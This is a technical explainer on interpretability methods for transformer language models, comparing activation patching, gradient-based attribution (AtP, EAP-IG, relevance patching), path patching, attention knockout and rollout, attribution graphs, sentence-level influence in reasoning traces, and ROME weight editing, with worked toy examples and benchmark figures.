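If the formula is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in a and b, it has ten coefficients, one for each of 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a line, it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Two lines give eight, but they must agree at the clean point, where they cross, so the experiments determine only seven of the ten. The other three are the undetermined 30.0% that Kadu and colleagues report. With five heads there are 56 coefficients, and five lines determine 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 of them, which leaves 40, or 71.4%, undetermined.

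These percentages describe the set of formulas a researcher might consider, not the share of a model's behaviour that patching misses. They also assume linear connections. If the connection includes a normalisation step, single-site patching can miss only terms of degree 5 or higher, and with a simple softmax it misses no polynomial. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching never missed a cubic formula completely. But in 171 of those runs, a difference of the kind shown above was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when the researchers patched both sites together than when they patched one, so single-site data would reveal it only weakly.

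The direct test is to patch both heads and apply the four-run formula to the pair. Write Y(A, B) for the score with both heads patched, Y(A) for the score with A patched and B held at its clean output, and Y(B) for the score with only B patched:

change in B's effect = Y(A, B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(clean)

Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the published connection from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size across 256 combinations of replacement outputs. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the changes stayed below both preregistered limits in all eight sentence templates.

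The researchers still call the result exploratory because they chose the original analysis after seeing the data. The replication also did not show whether the published connection differs from control heads, because most of the control values were too close to the computer's rounding error.

The small change is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for the same heads, because the two experiments treat the Name Mover differently. Kadu and colleagues fix its output, so the S-Inhibition head cannot act through its main route, which is changing the name the Name Mover attends to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the Name Movers recompute. The large interactions therefore probably arise in what the Name Movers attend to and copy, while the later layers combine the two heads' outputs almost additively.

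## Can gradients produce the same map at lower cost?

Exact patching takes a separate run for every entry in the map, so finer maps need far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from three passes through the model.

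### The linear estimate

Attribution patching uses the gradient of Y, ∇Y, which gives the rate at which Y changes as each number in a state changes. If a state moves by a small vector d, Y changes by about d · ∇Y, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. Attribution patching applies this first-order Taylor approximation to the whole step between the clean and corrupted states, even if that step is large.

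In denoising, the model is in the corrupted run and the state moves to its clean value, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run:

denoising effect ≈ [h(clean) − h(corrupted)] · ∇Y(corrupted run)

In noising, the state moves the other way, starting from the clean run. The noising effect is a fall in Y, so the two changes of sign cancel:

noising effect ≈ [h(clean) − h(corrupted)] · ∇Y(clean run)

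One forward pass on each prompt gives all the clean and corrupted states. A backward pass, as in training, then works back from Y to the embeddings and computes the gradient at every state. These three passes fill the whole map. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the 480-state map of a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about as much computation as four forward passes. A second backward pass, through the other run, gives the map for the opposite direction.

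The estimate is exact only if Y changes linearly with the patched value. In the three-token network traced by hand earlier, token 3's final value is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Let Y be the square of that value. The slope of Y is twice the value, so it is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. For token 1 after layer 1, the estimated denoising effect is therefore 0 instead of the exact 1, and the estimated noising effect is 4 instead of the exact 3.

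### Flat regions and integrated gradients

The error can be much larger when a function has flat regions. Suppose Y = sigmoid(10h − 5), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, and h goes from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run. Y rises from 0.007 to 0.993, so the true effect is about 0.987. The slope at h = 0 is only about 0.066, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.066, a fifteenth of the true effect. Taking the gradient from the clean run doesn't help, because the curve is just as flat at h = 1.

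Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope multiplied by the distance equals the total change. A computer approximates the average from the slopes at a few points. At h = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 0.45, 1.97, 1.97, 0.45 and 0.07. Their average is 0.980, close to the total change of 0.987.

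This also works for a state of 1,600 numbers. If the state moves in a straight line from its corrupted to its clean value while the rest of the run starts from the corrupted prompt, integrated gradients converge to the exact denoising effect. But each state needs its own series of passes, which takes more compute than patching it once. Practical versions use fewer passes by moving many activations together, which changes what they measure.

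### What completeness guarantees

When all the inputs move together from their corrupted to their clean values, the integrated gradients of the inputs add up to the total effect. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives this property, called completeness, as a formula:

sum over i of IG(i) = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)

It also holds for the states in any one row of a map, provided that the whole row moves together.

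Even when scores satisfy completeness, an individual score may not match the effect of any patching experiment. In the AND network, Y is the product of two states that rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. The slope of Y with respect to either state equals the value of the other, which averages 0.5. Each state therefore scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the total effect of 1. But exact patching gives each state a denoising effect of 0 and a noising effect of 1. Each state would also score 0.5 if Y were half their sum, so the scores can't be used to distinguish AND from addition.

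Completeness helps check that a calculation has accounted for the whole change, but dividing the total effect equally among all the tokens would satisfy it too. How the effect is divided among tokens also depends on the starting point, or baseline. Bau Lab lists zero vectors, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

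### Missed components

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter and then check the largest estimates with exact patching. This check removes components whose estimates are too high, but it misses important components whose estimates are near zero. Their method, AtP*, addresses two causes of these false negatives.

One failure occurs when attention is saturated. A head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, and the softmax turns the results into attention weights. When only one key varies, the softmax is exactly a sigmoid, so the gradient estimate can fail in the same way as in the example above. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the layers after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

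The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises Y by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect leaves less to cancel the direct effect. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the problem, so Kramár and colleagues recommend the repeated backward passes mainly for single pairs of prompts.

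"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives, such as patching random subsets of components, and AtP* improved on it. These tests measured how well the methods rank components, not whether the estimated effects have the right size.

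The components in these tests were also small (neurons and the vectors inside attention heads). Kramár and colleagues are less sure that gradients work for whole layers or windows of layers, where a patch makes a larger change. They suggest ordinary patching for these larger components, which are the kind used in the 2022 causal tracing maps.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. The propagation rules treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights, the number that each normalisation step divides by, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. This makes the calculation less sensitive to local slopes, and it still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

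Relevance patching consistently matched exact patching better than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and whole states. The comparison used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and eight models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

This is a large improvement for the coarse components that gradients handle badly, but the comparison covers only one task. Holding the attention weights constant also leaves out any effect that comes from changing where a head attends. The S-Inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit work this way, so a high correlation across all components could hide large errors for such heads.

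### Scoring connections

The same approximation can score edges, the connections between components. The score for the edge from component u to component v is the difference in u's output between the two runs, multiplied by the gradient at v's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so exact patching is slow even in a small model.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested this method, edge attribution patching, against an automated search that uses exact patching. On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching was better at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. However, it approximated exact patching poorly. On a task that involved completing Python documentation, the R² between its estimates and the exact effects was only 0.27.

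Syed and colleagues also found a best-fit slope of 0.53, which they interpret to mean that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of numbers with that correlation and equal spread would have a slope of 0.52. The slope mostly reflects scatter, so it is weak evidence of a uniform overestimate.

Edge attribution patching also fails when the score is the KL divergence from the clean output and the gradient comes from the clean run. The divergence is at its minimum there, so every gradient is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids this problem by moving between the clean and corrupted token embeddings in five steps and averaging the gradients. This method, EAP-IG, takes about five times as many gradient passes as edge attribution patching, regardless of the number of edges.

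Hanna and colleagues tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching, always higher than the correlation for standard edge attribution patching. But its total error was not consistently lower, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its ranking was better mainly among the top 50 or so edges.

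More integration steps would not necessarily remove the remaining error, because EAP-IG changes the whole input at once. Its gradients therefore come from runs in which every activation has changed, while exact patching changes a single edge.

The researchers also built circuits from the scores and measured how well each circuit preserved the model's behaviour when they corrupted all the other edges. On matching verbs to subjects, edge attribution patching found no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG succeeded with far fewer. On the indirect-object task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when the methods used the logit difference, compared with over 80% for exact patching.

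### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. They correct for it with the next term of the Taylor expansion:

½ d · (H d)

Here d is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of Y. In the squared toy network, this term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. Adding it to the denoising estimate of 0 gives the exact effect of 1, and subtracting it from the noising estimate of 4 gives the exact effect of 3. Real networks are not quadratic, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

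The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients (ten steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
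| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The last two rows are puzzling because these integrated gradients follow one head at a time, so their error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. In Pythia-410M, the error was still about 18% with 35 steps. In Gemma-2-2B, two different ways of following the path left nearly the same error. The cause is probably something other than coarse steps, such as rounding or a mismatch between the change the researchers estimated and the one they measured.

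A more basic problem is that the correction takes more compute than exact patching. The one-step version takes two backward passes per head and the five-step version takes ten, while exact patching is simpler and takes one forward pass per head. Zhang and Wang reduce the compute by correcting only heads whose second-order term is large relative to the estimate, but finding those heads already requires computing that term.

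Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the estimates with exact runs instead. They found that on a single prompt, the estimation errors for many components have the same sign. They therefore patch a small sample of components exactly, covering both high and low estimates, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining runs to measure the components with the largest estimates.

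With 256 exact runs per layer in Gemma-2-9B, shifting the gradient estimates by the median error of a sample lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because shifting by the median error of the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on some factual prompts reduced the error in average effects on new factual prompts by 75% to 79%. But the same approach raised the error by 52% on the indirect-object task in one Qwen model. Researchers should therefore check a learned correction against some exact runs on new prompts.

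### Benchmark comparisons

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods by the circuits they find. At each of ten circuit sizes, the researchers keep the highest-ranked edges, corrupt the rest and measure what share of the model's logit difference remains. They plot this share against circuit size and compute the area between the curve and 1, the level of the full model, so a smaller area is better.

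| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG with blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average result across the benchmark, although edge attribution patching did slightly better on some tasks. Selecting whole components instead of individual edges did poorly because including a component adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit.

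Exact patching performed best in GPT-2 small but fell far behind in Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests this may be because exact patching is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together, which is what the benchmark does. EAP-IG may have an advantage here because it takes its gradients from partly corrupted runs. A method can therefore do well on the benchmark by finding useful circuits, even if its scores don't match an exact map.

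*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

The choice of method can still change which components look important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and relevance patching on six tasks in five models. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example was only 0.36. If both rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with exact patching, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62, so on a typical example at least one method must fall short of 0.9. The circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index of 0.23) than the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56 on average).

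### Scores for input tokens alone

Researchers also use gradients to score only the input tokens, with one number per token. The simplest version, a saliency map, uses the size of the gradient at each embedding. Another version multiplies the gradient by the difference between the embedding and a baseline. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially the formula of edge attribution patching. This version estimates the layer 0 row of a patching map when the baseline is the corrupted prompt.

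For a pair of runs, that row contains little information. In the Space Needle trace, only the four subject tokens have different embeddings in the two runs, so "is", "in" and "downtown" score zero. The row can show which subject tokens matter, but it can't show the early site in the middle layers or the late site at "downtown". A baseline such as padding changes every embedding, so every token can get a score, but the row still contains no information about the layers. Bau Lab says input attribution shows what the model used but not how the model processed it.

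With token 3's final value as the score, the original toy network has the row (2, 0, 0) at layer 0. A different network could leave every value unchanged in its first layer and add twice token 1's value to token 3 in its second. Its row at layer 0 would be the same, so we could not distinguish the two networks using only a vector over inputs. After layer 1, the row is (1, 0, 1) in the original network but still (2, 0, 0) in the other, because only the original has moved half of the information to token 3 by then.

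## How can a map show which token passes information to which?

An effect map shows at which positions and layers a state matters, but not where its information came from or where it goes next. For example, a network might have five tokens, where tokens 1 and 2 start at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the others start at 0 in both. The first layer copies token 1's value to token 3 and token 2's value to token 4. The second layer writes the sum of tokens 3 and 4 to token 5, and this sum is Y. The denoising effects for tokens 1 to 5 are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) at layer 0, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) after layer 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) after layer 2. If the first layer instead copies token 1 to token 4 and token 2 to token 3, all fifteen entries stay the same, although the information takes different routes.

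A map can distinguish the two networks only if it has a number for each pair of sending and receiving positions. With causal masking, a ten-token prompt has 55 such pairs per layer, counting each position paired with itself, or 2,640 across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.

### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so a researcher can cut the link between two tokens by blocking one entry of the attention matrix. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout. The method sets the raw attention score for one receiver and one sender to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The softmax then gives that link a weight of zero and spreads its weight over the other positions. For example, blocking the first of three links with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 changes the weights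 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so a knockout also strengthens the links that remain.

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used only prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The receiver was always the last token. The senders were the subject tokens, the other tokens before the last one, which express the relation, or the last token itself. They blocked each group of senders from passing information to the receiver in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer. The resulting map has one value for each layer and sender group, all for a single receiver.

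Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the relation tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information from the relation tokens first and then from the subject tokens.

To see what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the state at the last subject token and listed the 50 most probable words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of listed words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to almost 50%. For the embeddings alone, the share averaged 19.3% using the best token of each subject. The researchers also set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs or attention blocks to zero at that position,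 and found that the early MLPs were the main source of these words.

Geva and colleagues combined these results into a three-step account of factual recall. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the state at its last token, the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right fact. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. Compared with the 2022 hypothesis, their account gives a larger role to the lower MLPs and to the weights of the attention heads, which often encode which attribute belongs to which subject. The account may not hold for Qwen and DeepSeek models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* blocked the outputs of whole modules in these models and confirmed the role of the early attention blocks.

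A knockout tests only the direct link, and only in the blocked layers. Information about "Beats Music" can still reach "by" through "owned", or in a layer outside the window. A knockout also removes a link from a clean run, so the rest of the model may compensate. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a link carries nothing.

### Patching one route

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the sender's other connections alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the indirect-object circuit. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of other heads or the final state that produces the logits. The method takes four runs:

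1. Run the corrupted prompt, which has three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from run 1 and every other head held at its output from run 2. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver with the value from run 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

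The change in the logit difference in run 4 is the route's effect. Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks every route through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so "direct" here means that no other attention head lies in between.

When Wang and colleagues made the final state the receiver, only a few heads had large effects, chiefly the three Name Movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) and the two Negative Name Movers. The S-Inhibition head L8H6 has a large noising effect under ordinary patching, but it is not in this group because it works through the Name Movers. It and the three other S-Inhibition heads appeared when the receiver was the Name Movers' queries. The two previous-token heads appeared when the receiver was the induction heads' keys. Each search gives a layer-by-head map for one receiver, and stacking the maps gives a matrix of senders and receivers. Edge attribution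 patching estimates a similar matrix from gradients.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input:

Y = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each copy its own label makes it possible to corrupt one route at a time:

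Y = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Suppose f0 doubles its input, f1 squares its input, and x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The clean score is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12.

| Corrupted copies | Routes | Y | Fall in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | f0 straight to the output | 10 | 2 |
| x3 | f0 through f1 | 4 | 8 |
| x1 and x3 | Everything through f0 | 2 | 10 |
| x2 | Input straight to f1 | 7 | 5 |
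| x2 and x3 | Everything into f1 | 3 | 9 |

Ordinary noising of f0 has an effect of 10, which path patching splits into 2 for the direct route and 8 for the route through f1. These add up to 10 because the output sums the two routes. But f1 squares the sum of its two inputs, so the separate effects of those inputs, 8 and 5, add up to more than their joint effect of 9.

A real model has too many routes to test each one. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all at each of the 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes even without counting positions and MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from a hypothesis about which routes matter, corrupt all the others together, and measure how much the output changes.

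Researchers tested this method on the standard explanation of induction. In that explanation, previous-token heads and induction heads together let a model repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In a two-layer attention-only model, the routes in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through more of the first-layer heads, mainly where those heads attend to their own position, raised the figure to 48.6%. A circuit description can therefore name the right heads but omit most of the routes they use.

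### Multiplying attention matrices

Both methods need new runs for each link they test. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, needs only the attention weights from one ordinary run. For each layer l, let M(l) be the attention matrix averaged over heads, with one row per receiver and one column per sender. Part of each state passes to the next layer unchanged, so the method averages M(l) with the identity matrix I and then multiplies the results:

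A(l) = 0.5 · M(l) + 0.5 · I

R = A(L) · … · A(2) · A(1)

Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers, and each layer's attention matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Averaging each matrix with the identity gives rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and multiplying the two layers' matrices gives (1, 0) and (0.4375, 0.5625). The rollout therefore attributes 43.75% of token 2's final state to token 1. This is the sum of two routes: information can move to token 2 in the first layer and stay there (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875), or stay at token 1 and move in the second layer (1 × 0.25 = 0.25).

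These numbers describe attention weights and do not measure the effect of any intervention. The formula leaves out the matrix that transforms what a head copies, so it would give the same result even if the head copied a zero vector. It also leaves out the MLPs and assumes that attention and the unchanged state always count equally. The rollout matrix can't have negative entries, so it can't show that a token makes the answer less likely. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also ignores which output is being explained, so the rollout is the same for "Paris" and "Rome". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the states evolve.

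Rollout can still agree with the results of interventions. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer without causal masking to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Across 2,000 sentences, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. For a larger model on a sentiment task, they compared rollout with input gradients instead and found a correlation of only 0.13.

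In GPT-style models, causal masking adds a bias towards early tokens. In the two-token example, token 1's share of token 2 is 1 − 0.75^L after L layers, or 97% after twelve layers, even though every layer splits token 2's attention equally between the two tokens. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying the method to such models.

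### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also sum over routes, but their links depend on the content of the states as well as the attention weights. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs from a large set of features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital". Each feature takes its input from the state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

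An attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each token position, the logits of likely outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from node s to node t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the linear routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The researchers keep the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, which makes these routes linear. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its total input, unlike patching effects, which generally do not add up this way.

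To measure influence along longer routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If G is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then G² contains the routes of two steps, G³ those of three, and so on. The total over all routes is

B = G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a logit gets 0.4 of its input from an embedding and 0.6 from a feature, and the feature gets 0.7 of its input from the same embedding and 0.3 from an error node. The embedding's influence on the logit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Taking absolute values makes helpful and harmful routes add instead of cancel, so B measures how much a node is involved rather than the effect of removing it.

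In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one of these words in the original model, the features for its first letter became weaker, as expected from the graph.

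Such checks are necessary because the graph describes a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways. Across pairs of features, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature in the original model. When the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

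The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from embeddings, 0.82 in the example above. The rest comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for making these graphs, reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a score of 0.617 on 100 prompts, the best of the four transcoder designs it tested. Error nodes therefore account for between about a fifth and two fifths of the influence in these graphs.

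Keeping the attention weights fixed also means that the graph cannot show why the model attended to a particular token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but not the reason for the attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to explain attention scores. A raw attention score is a product of the states at the receiver and the sender, so if each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. For "Sally", the important heads seemed to respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where these heads compute their attention scores,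 the model predicted other typical aunts' names. The method explains the raw scores but not the competition between positions in the softmax, so a researcher still has to check by hand why a head did not attend to the other tokens.

### Influence between sentences

Models that reason in writing before they answer produce texts too long for token-by-token maps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote to hard mathematics problems. The average solution had 4,208 tokens, which would give nearly 9 million pairs per layer. It had only 144 sentences, which give about 10,300 pairs in total.

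They filled the sentence matrix in two ways. The first, resampling, has the model write 100 continuations that keep a given sentence and 100 that start again from just before it. Among the second set, the researchers use only those in which the new sentence has a different meaning. The entry for a later sentence is the difference in how often a similar sentence appears:

influence = P(later sentence appears, original kept) − P(later sentence appears, original replaced)

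The second way is to knock out attention to whole sentences. The researchers keep the text fixed, block all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measure the resulting KL divergence at each later token. They then average these values over the tokens of each later sentence.

The two matrices had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Part of the disagreement comes from random variation in the resampling, but the methods also measure different things. Changing a sentence can lead the model to write different intermediate steps, which then change the later sentence. Resampling includes this indirect effect, while blocking attention excludes it because the intermediate text stays the same.

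In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, decided in sentence 12 to check this, and computed 19 by another method. It noticed the conflict in sentence 43, returned to it in sentence 65, and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count. The peaks in the knockout matrix match this sequence, linking sentence 12 to 43, 43 to 65, and 12 to 66. Resampling identified sentence 13, where the model began the second method, as the turning point towards the right answer. Bogdan and colleagues caution that blocking attention puts the model in an abnormal state and that their methods do not fully handle conclusions that several earlier sentences support independently.

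*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which instead deletes each sentence of the question and the solution in turn and measures the average log-probability of the tokens in each later sentence. Each deletion takes one run, which fills a whole row of the matrix, so the number of runs grows with the number of sentences, not the number of pairs. A linear model then turns the measurements into influence scores. If each run deletes only one sentence and the fit has no penalty on large scores, each score is the fall in log-probability, which makes it a noising effect for text. It therefore shares noising's weakness under OR, because if two sentences state the same result, deleting only one of them may change little.

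On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's scores predicted how the model responds to changes in the text better than the sentence knockout's scores did, by up to 15% to 30% depending on the model. This test favours a method that measures such responses directly. It also uses a fixed text, so unlike resampling, it does not test whether the model would have reached the same conclusion through different reasoning.

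Some newer models reason in a series of internal vectors instead of written sentences. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on one step at a time in two such models and produced the same kind of matrix for six steps. It also included matrices for models that write out their steps.

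## Does a peak show where information is stored?

Suppose an effect map for "The Space Needle is in downtown" peaks at the last token of the name, in the middle layers. A researcher might conclude that the state there carries the information that leads to "Seattle", that the layer computes that information, or that the layer's weights store it. Patching directly tests only the first claim. If restoring a state brings back the answer, the state contains something that differs between the two runs and that later layers use.

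The claim that a layer computes the information needs more evidence, because the state at that layer includes everything that lower layers have added. A researcher has to isolate the layer's own output, as Meng and colleagues did when they severed the MLPs, and assume that the rest of the model works normally during the intervention.

Storage is even harder to test, because the weights are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Given the text "The Space Needle is in Seattle. The Space Needle is in", a model can copy the answer from the first sentence. The heads that copy it would have large effects, but their weights don't have to contain anything about the Space Needle. To conclude that a layer stores the fact, a researcher has to assume that the layer's input identifies only the subject, so that the link to Seattle must come from the layer's weights.

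The link between a landmark and its city may not be stored in any one layer. For example, a network's first layer could turn landmarks into codes (Space Needle to 7, Eiffel Tower to 4) and its second layer could turn codes into cities (7 to Seattle, 4 to Paris). If the corrupted prompt names the Eiffel Tower, restoring the clean state after either layer brings back "Seattle", although neither layer alone stores the fact. Editing either layer can also move the Space Needle to Paris, by changing its code to 4 or by making code 7 mean Paris. A successful edit therefore shows that the answer depends on the edited layer, but not that the layer contained the fact.

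### The original evidence for storage

Meng and colleagues tested storage by editing weights with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory. The vector of neuron activations is a key, k, and the MLP's output is the value, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Average the neuron activations at the last subject token over 50 short random texts that end with the name. This gives the key k*.
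2. Use gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model predict "Paris" and barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* produces v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys commonly occur, and including it limits the damage to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k* has length 1, the output for any other key k changes by (k* · k)(v* − Wk*). The output for a key at right angles to k* therefore stays the same, while the output for a key whose dot product with k* is 0.1 changes by a tenth as much as the output for k*.

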